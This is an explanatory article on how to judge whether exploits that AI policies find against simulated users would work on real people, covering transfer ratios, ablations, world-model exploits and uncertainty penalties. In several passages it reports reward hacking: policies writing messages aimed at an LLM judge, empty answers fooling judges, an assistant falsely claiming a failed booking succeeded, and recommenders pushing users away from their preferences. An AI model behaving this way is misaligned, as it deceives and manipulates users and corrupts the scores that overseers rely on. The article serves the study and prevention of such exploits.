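# How to tell whether an exploit found in a simulated user would work on people

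## Simulated users, exploits and the two explanations

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system. Most simulated users of conversational systems are language models, but others are statistical models of human choices or a few hand-written equations. The AI system has a policy, which is its learned rule for choosing what to do next, and training changes the policy so that it earns higher scores. The policy may pick up an exploit, which is a behavior that earns a high score by triggering a weakness in whatever responds to or scores the behavior. For example, a hotel-booking assistant might learn that a certain phrase makes simulated customers agree to almost any offer.

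Although the phrase works on simulated users, it may not work on real customers. The simulated users may respond to it because of a flaw that no person shares, or because they exaggerate a real human tendency. To judge which explanation is right, one needs to know roughly how simulated users work and why optimization is so good at finding their weak points.

Developers use simulated users because real people are slow and expensive, and an unfinished system can harm them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, wanted to train an adversary to steer people's choices, but ruled out training it on people directly because humans respond too slowly and the training needs too many samples. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that a half-trained assistant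 cannot harm a simulated user. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on math tutoring and document writing, the best simulated users reached a rank correlation above 0.7 with human evaluation at 3 percent of the cost.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulated user produces the user's side of the conversation and may also grade the AI system. An exploit can affect either the simulated user's replies or the grade. Sometimes a separate reward model, trained to predict human approval, does the grading, and an exploit may then raise the grade without changing anything the simulated user does.

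### How developers build simulated users

The most transparent simulated users have hand-written preference dynamics, the rules by which a user's preferences change over an interaction. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) builds one to study the systems that choose what people see in a feed. The vector u represents the user's current preferences, x represents an item, and u·x is the value the user gets from that item. The user picks an item with probability proportional to the item's share of the list on offer, multiplied by e^(β u·x). The user nearly always picks a close match when β is high and chooses more randomly when it is low. Each choice is followed by a state transition, one step of change in the simulated user's beliefs, preferences or mood. In this model, the user drifts toward preferences that the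 recommender seems likely to satisfy, a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from economic theory.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this use of existing theory with learning the rules from data. Dezfouli and colleagues learned them from the choices of 484 people in a simple game. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger example, Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of people outside its training data, including when the cover story changes and in some new kinds of task. However, those tests used experiments that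 researchers had designed for other purposes, not inputs that an optimizer had picked for their effect on the model.

Developers of conversational assistants mostly use a simpler method, in which they prompt an ordinary language model to play a human user with a certain goal and let it talk to the assistant. This needs no human data, but the model has already been trained as a helpful assistant, and it keeps some of those habits when it plays the user. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks and found that the simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and showed little of the frustration that people expressed.

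One response is to fine-tune a language model on messages that real people wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, started from 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had another model summarize what each person wanted, then trained their own model, UserLM, to write the person's next message or end the conversation, given the summary and the conversation so far. When UserLM replaced GPT-4o in the role of the user, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate on coding and math problems fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, add a reward for messages that a judge model cannot tell from the real user's.

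A model that learns from people won't necessarily resemble them closely on every task. UserLM scored 62.0 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 76.0 for the best role-playing model and 92.7 for people.

### How optimization finds the weak points

A policy can exploit even a good simulated user. The booking assistant's developers might train it with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In one common version, group relative policy optimization, the assistant holds several conversations, say eight, with the same simulated customer. In this example, the customer declines in seven, which score 0, and books in one, which scores 1. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, giving the successful conversation about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training then makes what the assistant wrote in the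 successful conversation more likely and what it wrote in the others less likely.

Suppose the successful conversation contained an odd phrase. If the phrase had nothing to do with the booking, it will also appear in later failures, and training won't reinforce it overall. If it caused the booking, it will keep appearing in successes, and after enough rounds the assistant will use it all the time. The procedure doesn't check why the customer agreed. Developers often freeze the simulated user during training, as in *MIMESIS* (2026), so a weak point stays in place however long the assistant takes to find it.

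A behavior's high score from a simulated user may partly reflect the simulation's errors. Write S for the score that the behavior earns from the simulated user, H for the score it would earn from people, and E for the simulation's error, so that S = H + E. Training selects for S, which can be high because H is high or because E is. Suppose that H and E are independent and normally distributed across the behaviors available to the policy. If a behavior's S is above average, the expected share of that advantage that would carry over to people is var(H) / (var(H) + var(E)). When the standard deviation of E is twice that of H, this share is one fifth. Real errors need not be normally distributed. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommender systems that act as agents, also warns that small mistakes in a simulated user's responses compound over a long interaction. For example,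 if a simulation overstates each state transition by 5 percent and these errors multiply, it is off by a factor of about 2.7 after twenty steps.

The same search works on every kind of simulated user. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built weak points into their simulated users by making their choices less random in two regions of the space of preferences, since predictable users are easier to engage. The recommender they trained for long-term engagement exploited this by driving users out of their original preferences and into one of those regions. It earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. Measured by users' original preferences, its content scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the other recommender's content. Carroll and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the same result with real users.

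With a model fitted to human choices, the danger is covariate shift, a difference between the situations the model learned from and those in which researchers use it. Over 100 trials, the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues had to make a player prefer a target square to another square, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to place the other square's rewards on trials where the player was unlikely to pick that square and see them. The model's training data came from people playing without such an opponent, yet the exploit largely worked on people too. The fitted model chose the target square on 76.4 percent of trials, and 157 new people chose it on 70 percent.

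Role-playing models gave a worse result in *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. One agent trained with the customer's temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's wording, at 0.1, and another trained with it at 1.0. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher training rewards. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, while its score with DeepSeek stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer eventually overtook it. The simulated customer had no part in the grading, because the reward came from a check of the final database, but it could still give away extra hints during the conversation. The curves show overfitting to one simulator, but they don't show which phrases were responsible, and the GPT-4.1 customer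 was also simulated.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on 283 people. An assistant trained against a role-playing model earned more reward from that model, yet people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. For an assistant trained against a fine-tuned simulator, the figure was 58 percent. That is a real gain, but a fine-tuned simulator has limits too. Its training conversations all involved two older OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, so an assistant that behaves unlike those models takes the simulator outside its data. Training the simulator by trial and error can also go wrong. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that several rewards for naturalness made simulated conversations easier to recognize as fake than using no such reward.

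### Simulator artifacts and exaggerated human tendencies

A simulator artifact is a response that occurs in the simulation but not in people. In an invented example, the booking assistant learns to write "request resolved" in square brackets before each offer, and simulated customers then accept nearly everything. The language model that simulates them was trained on thousands of support transcripts in which that tag comes just before the customer says thank you and leaves, so it continues the pattern. A person would ignore the tag and go on comparing prices.

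An exaggerated human tendency is a response that people also show, for a similar reason, but more weakly. Suppose the assistant learns instead to write that only two rooms are left, and simulated customers drop their other requirements and book at once. Some real customers would also hurry a little because they don't want to lose the room, but most would still check the price and location.

Both exploits look alike in the training log: a sentence appears, and bookings jump.

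### The transfer ratio

To compare the simulation with people, one needs a common measure. The transfer ratio is the exploit's effect on people divided by its effect on the simulation, both measured against a control, which is the same interaction without the exploit:

transfer ratio = (people's result with the exploit − people's result with the control) ÷ (the simulation's result with the exploit − the simulation's result with the control)

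Say that the sentence about two rooms raises bookings by simulated customers by 40 percentage points. The table gives five invented results for people.

| Change in people's bookings | Transfer ratio | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | −0.25 | People react the opposite way, perhaps because the sentence annoys them |
| 0 points | 0 | A simulator artifact |
| +8 points | 0.2 | An exaggerated human tendency |
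| +38 points | 0.95 | A faithful response |
| +60 points | 1.5 | A real response that the simulation understates |

Simulations do go wrong in several of these ways. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic human experiments on ten language models, describing the participant to each model in four different ways. The models reproduced some effects, missed or reversed others, and got the size of others wrong. They agreed with the human studies on whether an effect exists and its direction at rates between 0.36 and 0.59. No model scored above 0.29 on effect size, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated results would give.

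The most common error in simulated users seems to be exaggerating human effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons, and in both the language models overestimated human effect sizes. In one, covering 156 experiments, some models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. The exaggeration will probably be greater for exploits than for these textbook effects, because an optimizer has selected the exploits for how strongly simulated users respond.

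The ratio alone doesn't show whether an exploit is an exaggerated human tendency or an artifact of the simulation. Suppose the bracketed tag raises real bookings by 2 points, for a ratio of 0.05. The simulation might be exaggerating a human tendency twentyfold. Or a few people might have taken the tag for an official confirmation, while the simulated customers were continuing a pattern from support transcripts. In that case the two responses share only a direction, so the simulated one is still an artifact, and the small human effect needs its own explanation. Even a middling ratio can mislead. In the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the ratio is (70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50), or about 0.76, if an even split between the squares serves as the control. That looks like mild exaggeration, but Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the gap could also have arisen because the people who supplied the training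 data came from a different population than the people who faced the adversary.

Whether an exploit works on people therefore depends on which people one means. Human effects vary between studies. For example, people tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. Liu and colleagues list a standardized effect of 1.05 for the original study of this tendency and 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97 for later work. A simulation that matched the original exactly would have a transfer ratio from about 0.3 to 1, depending on which study it was compared with. Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. If 2 percent of people respond as strongly as the simulation and everyone else ignores the exploit, the ratio is 1 for that 2 percent but 0.02 for the whole population, which makes the exploit look like an artifact. Williams, Carroll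 and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a policy can single out a minority of that size, in experiments with simulated users.

### Two errors and two kinds of test

Dismissing a real weakness as an artifact of the simulated user leaves people exposed to it. The usual fix for an artifact, changing the simulated user until it stops responding to the exploit, can make this worse. If people would respond the same way, the change removes the only test that had revealed the weakness, and a policy that has already learned the exploit may use it on people after deployment without further warning.

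The opposite error is to treat an artifact as real. Developers then work to protect people from a phrase that has no effect on them, and their findings mislead readers about the danger. The flaw also stays in the simulated user, where it can be exploited again in the next training run. Teams with a release date are probably more tempted to blame the simulator, while teams that look for dangerous behavior are more tempted to accept the exploit as real.

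Two kinds of test can help decide between the explanations without an experiment on people. The first, a frequency-based test, is a search for evidence of whether, and how often, people have responded as the simulation does. The evidence may come from chat logs, sales records or published experiments. For the sentence about two rooms, a booking site could look up how customers behaved when such notices appeared. The test's weakness is that optimization produces behaviors nobody has tried before. Existing records are unlikely to show how people react to a bracketed tag in front of a hotel offer, and a lack of records is poor evidence that they would not react.

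A mechanism-based test checks whether the simulated response arises, strengthens and fades under the conditions, called moderators, that govern the human one. If simulated customers hurry because rooms are scarce, they should hurry less when the assistant writes that 200 rooms are left. If they book just as fast, scarcity is not the reason they hurry, even if the assistant's sentence seems to be about scarcity. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* similarly tests whether language models' responses to defaults and recommendations fit the value of the cue and resemble what people do. The models diverged from people systematically, and some made decisions without acquiring any information. This kind of test can work on an exploit that no person has encountered, provided that psychologists already know what strengthens and weakens the human tendency it resembles.

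## Isolating the exploit and ruling out impossible responses

Both kinds of test need a clear description of the exploit. A training log shows only that the policy changed its behavior and the score went up. The cause may be a single phrase, a combination of phrases, or a bug in the code that counts bookings.

### Reproducing and shrinking the exploit

The first step is to freeze the policy and run it again, alongside a control, on new simulated customers with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). The score in the training log overstates the effect because training selected the behavior partly for lucky results in those runs. The new runs don't have this bias, so the simulated effect used in the transfer ratio should come from them.

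Suppose 20 of 100 simulated customers book in the control group, and 60 of 100 book when the assistant writes its bracketed tag. The difference is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An effect of 5 points would need about 550 conversations in each group to reach even two standard errors.

Retraining the policy from several seeds also helps. If every run finds the same trick, the weak point is easy to reach. If only one run in five finds it, the weak point still exists, and more runs would probably find it with longer training.

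The next step is to shorten the exploit to the text that the effect depends on. You can start by deleting half of the assistant's message and rerunning the conversations. If the effect survives, you keep the shorter version. If it doesn't, you restore that half and delete the other. You then repeat this with smaller and smaller pieces until any further deletion removes the effect. Programmers use the same method to find the part of an input that crashes a program. You can then paste the remaining fragment into ordinary conversations that the policy had no part in. If bookings jump there too, the fragment is enough on its own. Otherwise, it depends on something earlier in the original conversation, which you need to restore.

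The fragment alone can provide a lot of evidence about the cause. If the sentence about two remaining rooms still works when only the word "rooms" is left, the simulated customers probably aren't responding to scarcity. The full sentence is still worth keeping, because it may work for a different reason than the fragment does, and any later test on people needs a version that makes sense to them.

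### Replacing one component at a time

The score depends on the user's text, the preference dynamics and sometimes a reward model. It also depends on ordinary software, such as the prompts, the hotel database and the code that decides whether a booking took place. That code alone can explain an exploit. If it counts a booking whenever the customer's message contains "book it", then "please don't book it" is scored as a success.

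When one prompted language model plays the user, it produces both the user's text and the changes in the user's preferences, but developers can separate some parts of the simulation. Williams and colleagues used one model to rate the assistant's messages from 1 to 10 as the user would. In some conversations, a separately prompted transition model estimated how likely the user was to act on harmful advice. This design lets developers replace the rating model without changing the transition model, or the reverse.

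The procedure is to replace one component, leave the others unchanged, and measure the exploit's effect against the control again. The control has to be rerun after each replacement because some replacements, such as a stricter reward model, lower every score. The simplest replacement is often a constant or a recording. In the invented results below, the exploit added 40 points to a score out of 100 before any component was replaced.

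| Component | A simple replacement | Effect after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| User text | Replay the customer's messages from the control | 38 points |
| Preference dynamics | Hold preferences at their starting values | 41 points |
| Reward model | Have a person grade the transcripts | 2 points |
| Surrounding software | Count the bookings by hand | 39 points |

Here the reward model produces nearly all of the effect, and the simulated customer has almost nothing to do with it.

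Replacing one component at a time may not identify a single cause. If replacing either of two components removes the effect, the exploit needs both. For example, the tag might make the simulated customer sound grateful, and the reward model might then overrate gratitude. If no single replacement removes the effect, two components may each be enough to produce it. Replacing components in pairs would show this. Or a replacement may have the same flaw as the original, which is likely when developers trained both on the same data.

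### Exploits that involve no person

If the score rises while the simulated user's words and choices stay the same, the exploit is acting on the grading. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate people and had other models judge many of the results. In one social task, the models learned to add statements meant for the judge to the dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. The social interaction didn't improve. A detector found such statements in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases, and penalizing them during training brought the rate close to zero. In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the models learned to give short, generic replies like "I'm fine", which contain little to mark down.

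An exploit of the grader can still reflect human preferences, since a reward model trained on human approval may overrate a feature that people do like. Researchers can check whether the exploit's meaning matters by replacing it with nonsense of the same length and layout. If the nonsense works as well, the effect doesn't depend on the content of the message. Matching the length is important because people also respond to features other than content, and a long answer may impress them whatever it says.

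Language-model judges often fail this check. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On one dataset, general-purpose models accepted these responses at average rates ranging from under 1 percent to about 66 percent, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a model they were training began to write almost nothing except empty openings. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a judge passed meaningless placeholder answers and the model in training soon produced only those. No person comparing such a response with the correct answer would accept it, so these exploits are artifacts of the judge.

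A simulated user may also act on information that it never received in the conversation. For example, if the developers mistakenly put the hotel's full database record into the simulated customer's prompt, the customer might ask about the pool before the assistant has mentioned one. A single case could be a lucky guess, so testers can vary a hidden fact at random, such as the number of free rooms in the record, from 1 to 10, while keeping the assistant's messages the same. If the customers' choices follow the hidden number over many conversations, the information is leaking.

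Ignorance, on the other hand, is quite realistic. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations in which a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded, and users gave it good ratings. A real customer who couldn't see the error might well give a good rating too, so this exploit passes the check.

### Constraints on state transitions

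The simulated user's state can also change in ways a person's never would, or in ways that nothing in the data supports. A short checklist catches most of these cases.

| Constraint | Example of a violation | What the violation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user responds only to what has reached them | Choices follow a hidden room count | A leak, impossible for a person |
| The user picks only from what is on offer | The customer books a hotel that isn't available | An error in the simulation |
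| Values stay in range and probabilities add up to 1 | The chances of picking three hotels add up to 1.3 | An error in the software |
| Fixed facts stay fixed | The customer's date of birth changes between messages | An error, unless the customer is lying or mistaken |
| An empty turn changes little | A blank message from the assistant reverses the customer's preferences | An unlikely response |
| One step is no larger than the steps in the data | A lifelong taste disappears after one sentence | An unlikely response |

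Suppose a simulated customer rates the importance of a central location at 8.0 out of 10, and would pick hotels A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the bracketed tag, the rating is 2.5 and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Both ratings are in range and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the software has made no obvious mistake. But the rating fell by 5.5 in one turn, whereas the largest fall in the 10,000 recorded turns the simulation is based on was 1.5.

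That makes the response suspicious but not impossible. If a fall of more than 1.5 had probability p on each turn, and turns were independent, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 turns would be (1 − p)^10,000. This is below 5 percent when p is above about 0.0003, so the records rule out only rates higher than that, with 95 percent confidence. On a site with a million customers, about 300 could still have such a fall on any given turn. The tag never appeared in the records, so even this limit may not hold for customers who see it.

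### World Models and added randomness

The best-known example of a policy that exploited impossible transitions comes from *World Models* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of a video game in which a player moved at random while monsters threw fireballs. They trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die, and then trained a policy entirely inside the network's simulation of the game. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, describes such an agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

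Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random by raising its temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, the trained policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation, out of a possible 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random lasted 210. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. At 1.30, both figures fell to around 750 because the imitation had become too hard to learn from. Randomness helped because a trick that depends on a precise flaw is less reliable when the next moment is harder to predict. The agents in *LOGIGEN* that trained with a more varied customer fit this pattern. But randomness wouldn't remove a steady bias, so a simulated customer who overreacts to scarcity on average will still do so at a higher temperature.

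At the experiment's lowest temperature, the monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so the policy didn't need a trick to survive. A random player inside the imitation would have survived too, so running one as a control should have revealed this. The policy could also read the network's hidden state, its internal memory, which gave it far more information than a player of the real game gets. A policy trained on simulated customers may have a similar advantage if it can read their private instructions.

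Later theory suggests that developers can't remove every such flaw. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned environment exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. For example, simulated customers might book more often with an assistant that writes the tag, while real customers book more often with one that compares prices clearly. The paper proves that when the set of available policies is large enough, such a pair exists unless the two environments rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. A relaxed definition that tolerates small reversals does allow a guarantee for policies that don't plan too far ahead. The proof shows only that some reversal exists, so developers still have to test whether a particular exploit is an example of one.

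### Penalizing uncertainty

Researchers who train policies in learned environments often try to keep them away from places where the environment is unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty is an estimate of how wrong the learned environment may be about the next step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if the estimate is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total in the learned environment is no higher than its true total in the real one. A policy that still scores well after the penalty would then also score well in the real environment. But nobody can verify that the estimate is never too small without knowing the true error, so in practice they use the learned model's predicted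 variance as the estimate.

A common alternative is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is meant to capture uncertainty from a lack of data rather than randomness in the environment. Penalizing these differences works well enough that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a version of the penalty to train policies for real robots.

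For the booking assistant, suppose five simulated customers, each a separately trained model, predict the probability of a booking after three different messages. The uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the five predictions, and λ is 1.

| Message | Five predictions | Average | Uncertainty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two rooms left" | 0.60, 0.58, 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
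| An unfamiliar phrase | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| The bracketed tag | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The penalty catches the unfamiliar phrase, where the models can only guess, but misses the tag because all five models learned from similar support transcripts and make the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement among judges can't reveal a mistake they all share. In a simple case with J judges, they split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part d that is the judge's own. If these parts are independent, the panel's average score has an error variance of var(c) + var(d)/J, while the expected disagreement is var(d) × (J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on the shared part. With five judges, var(c) = 4 and var(d) = 1, the error variance is 4.2 and the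 disagreement is 0.8. With var(c) = 0 and var(d) = 5, the panel is more accurate even though its judges disagree five times as much, because the error variance is 1 and the disagreement is 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify the shared error without further assumptions. Identifying it takes an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure can look like an error that all the judges share.

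Experimental results are consistent with this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models had similar patterns of error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdict of several evaluators improved at first. With more training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell.

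The penalty can also count against real human responses. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) points out that in recommender systems, the penalty favors items the system has often recommended and neglects rare ones, whose effects are less certain. A new kind of message that sways people could get the same heavy penalty as the unfamiliar phrase in the table. High uncertainty is a good reason to collect data on people, but it doesn't show that the exploit is an artifact.

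### When people do what the model forbids

An obvious objection to ruling out responses as impossible is that people sometimes do things that a simple model excludes. They convert to a religion or give up smoking overnight. Psychologists have also known since the early 1970s that people can reverse their preferences, choosing one of two gambles but asking a higher price for the other.

How many responses a model rules out depends on its assumptions. In Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, for example, preferences are directions on a circle, and most users start near 130 degrees. Each list of items changes what the user expects future lists to contain, and these expectations affect where the user's preferences drift. The value of content under the user's present preferences slows the drift. The user's next state depends only on the current state and the latest list.

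This allows a user to drift a long way if the lists lead there. It rules out changes caused by anything else, such as a friend's advice or a news story, because the equations don't include them. Under the choice rule, if items x and y are equally common on the list, the user picks x over y in the ratio e^(β(u·x − u·y)), whatever else the list contains. A third item therefore can't change which of the two the user favors unless it first changes the user's preferences. With people, a third item sometimes can, for example when an overpriced option makes a similar but cheaper one look like a bargain.

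Carroll and colleagues expect real users to be more complicated, with preferences that also depend on beliefs about the world. They also say that assuming people have fixed preferences is a limitation.

Learning the dynamics from data helps only partly. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 ten-step histories of their simulated users, then used it to predict what the recommender trained for long-term engagement would do. The network estimated that the recommender's content would score 1.28 by the users' original preferences, but the true score in the simulation was −0.08. It had underestimated how far the recommender would pull users from their original tastes. Anyone who treated its predictions as the limit of what was possible might have dismissed a shift that did occur in the simulation.

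Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one person a day jumps from 0 to 10 on some scale. The average rises by only 0.1 a day, so a limit based on it would rule out every change that occurred. Limits on step size should therefore come from individual records taken often enough to show when each change happened.

Undesirable changes are also easy to confuse with impossible ones. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, such as those that would happen under random recommendations, and penalize a recommender for causing other shifts. Training with this penalty raised the content's score, as judged by users' original preferences, to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30 percent. The method is meant to flag unwanted influence, so people may be entirely capable of a shift that it flags.

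At this stage, the only reason to dismiss an exploit is that it depends on a response no person could give, whatever their psychology. For example, people can't follow a number they have never seen and can't infer, and they can't be swayed by a message that changed only the grader's score. Inconsistent preferences aren't enough to dismiss an exploit, because some people do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the simulated response breaks a psychological assumption or goes beyond the data, the simulation gives no good evidence about people either way, and the exploit needs further tests.

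A response that is clearly impossible for real people may explain only part of an exploit's effect. Suppose the sentence about two rooms raises simulated bookings by 40 points, but the simulated customers could also see the hidden room count. The developers should close the leak and rerun both the exploit and the control. If the effect falls to 6 points, the leak caused most of it, but the remaining 6 could still be a response to scarcity that real customers share.

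## Checking how often people respond this way

Once the impossible responses have been excluded, the next step is to find out how often, if ever, people have responded as the simulated users do. Four tests are based on frequency, and the record search comes first because it needs the fewest assumptions.

| Test | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record search | How often people gave this response in this situation | Records that include the situation |
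| Likelihood test | How probable the response is under a model fitted to people | A fitted model other than the simulated user |
| Distribution test | Whether simulated users show the same mix of behaviors as people | Many real and simulated conversations with similar goals |
| Discriminator test | Whether a judge can tell simulated replies from real ones | Real and simulated replies to the same messages |

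### Searching records of the same situation

Suppose 60 percent of simulated customers book after the assistant writes that only two rooms are left. A booking site might find the following in its logs (the numbers are invented).

| Customers in the logs | Number | Share who booked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the chat | 100,000 | 5% |
| Those who asked for a room on certain dates | 20,000 | 20% |
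| Those who asked for a room and then saw a low-stock notice | 1,500 | 31% |

The simulated customers all wanted a room and all saw the notice, so the last row is the right comparison. The simulated rate is about twice the human rate in that row. It is twelve times the rate in the first row, but that row includes people who only wanted a receipt or had a question about cancellation. Both rates have to be conditional on the same situation, which here means measuring the probability of booking given the request and the notice.

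Even the last row doesn't show how much the notice affected bookings. Sites display such notices for hotels that are selling fast, and many of those customers would have booked anyway. If the site ever showed the notice to a random half of its customers, the difference in booking rates between the two halves is much better evidence.

Real conversations with AI systems vary just as much by situation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships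 and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If simulated users accept flattering falsehoods about a breakup, checking this against the overall average would therefore mean comparing them largely with programmers.

Logs also miss a lot. Sharma and colleagues could tell that a user had acted on a false belief, or regretted sending a message the assistant wrote, only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and treat that figure as a likely lower bound.

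### Giving people the simulator's tasks

When the logs contain nothing comparable, researchers can have people play the simulator's role. Zhou and colleagues did this when they compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. Each person read an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played that customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The simulators talked to the same agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could see how much people differ from one another.

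The table gives some of the largest differences, as shares of the user's messages.

| Behavior | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Politeness | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM) |
| Change of strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

To score the agreement on each behavior, Zhou and colleagues double the smaller rate, divide by the sum of the two rates and multiply by 100. GPT-4o's score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. A simulator that expresses uncertainty twice as often as people gets the same score, 67, as one that expresses it half as often. The raw rates are more useful than the score for judging an exploit because they show whether the simulator responds a certain way more or less often than people do.

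These differences changed how many tasks the agent completed. It completed 63.6 percent with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. With the four simulators that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behavior, it completed fewer than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, so it may not be a sign that they are realistically difficult customers.

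The same comparison works for an exploit that raises the simulated user's rating. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than half the scale higher than people did. A high simulated rating for a warm, chatty phrase may therefore come mostly from this general leniency.

In one part of the comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured reactions to the agent's errors by counting accusations, emotional words and changes of strategy across all of a user's messages, not just those that followed an error. The resulting rate depends on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as on how users react to them. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 20 percent of its turns with people, who complain about half of them, and in 10 percent of its turns with simulated customers, who complain about all of them. Both groups complain in 10 percent of their messages, yet the simulated customers are twice as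 likely to complain about any given mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show how users respond to a particular failure. This also limits what can be concluded from a result in *ODYSSIM*, where Zhou and colleagues report that their own simulator scored 93.2 for reactions, almost the same as the 93.5 for people.

The human sample has limits too. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, and most were English speakers in the United States. There were only three human conversations per task, which is enough to compare general habits but not nearly enough to estimate how often people respond in a certain way to a particular message.

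### Estimating the probability with a fitted model

A model fitted to human behavior can help when the records contain similar situations but not the same one. For a choice among three hotels, the model gives the probability of each choice directly. For text, a language model trained on human messages gives the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. Researchers usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity:

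perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 8 means a model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. Their largest model had a perplexity of 4.95 on human messages it hadn't seen, compared with 12.54 for a model of the same size without this training.

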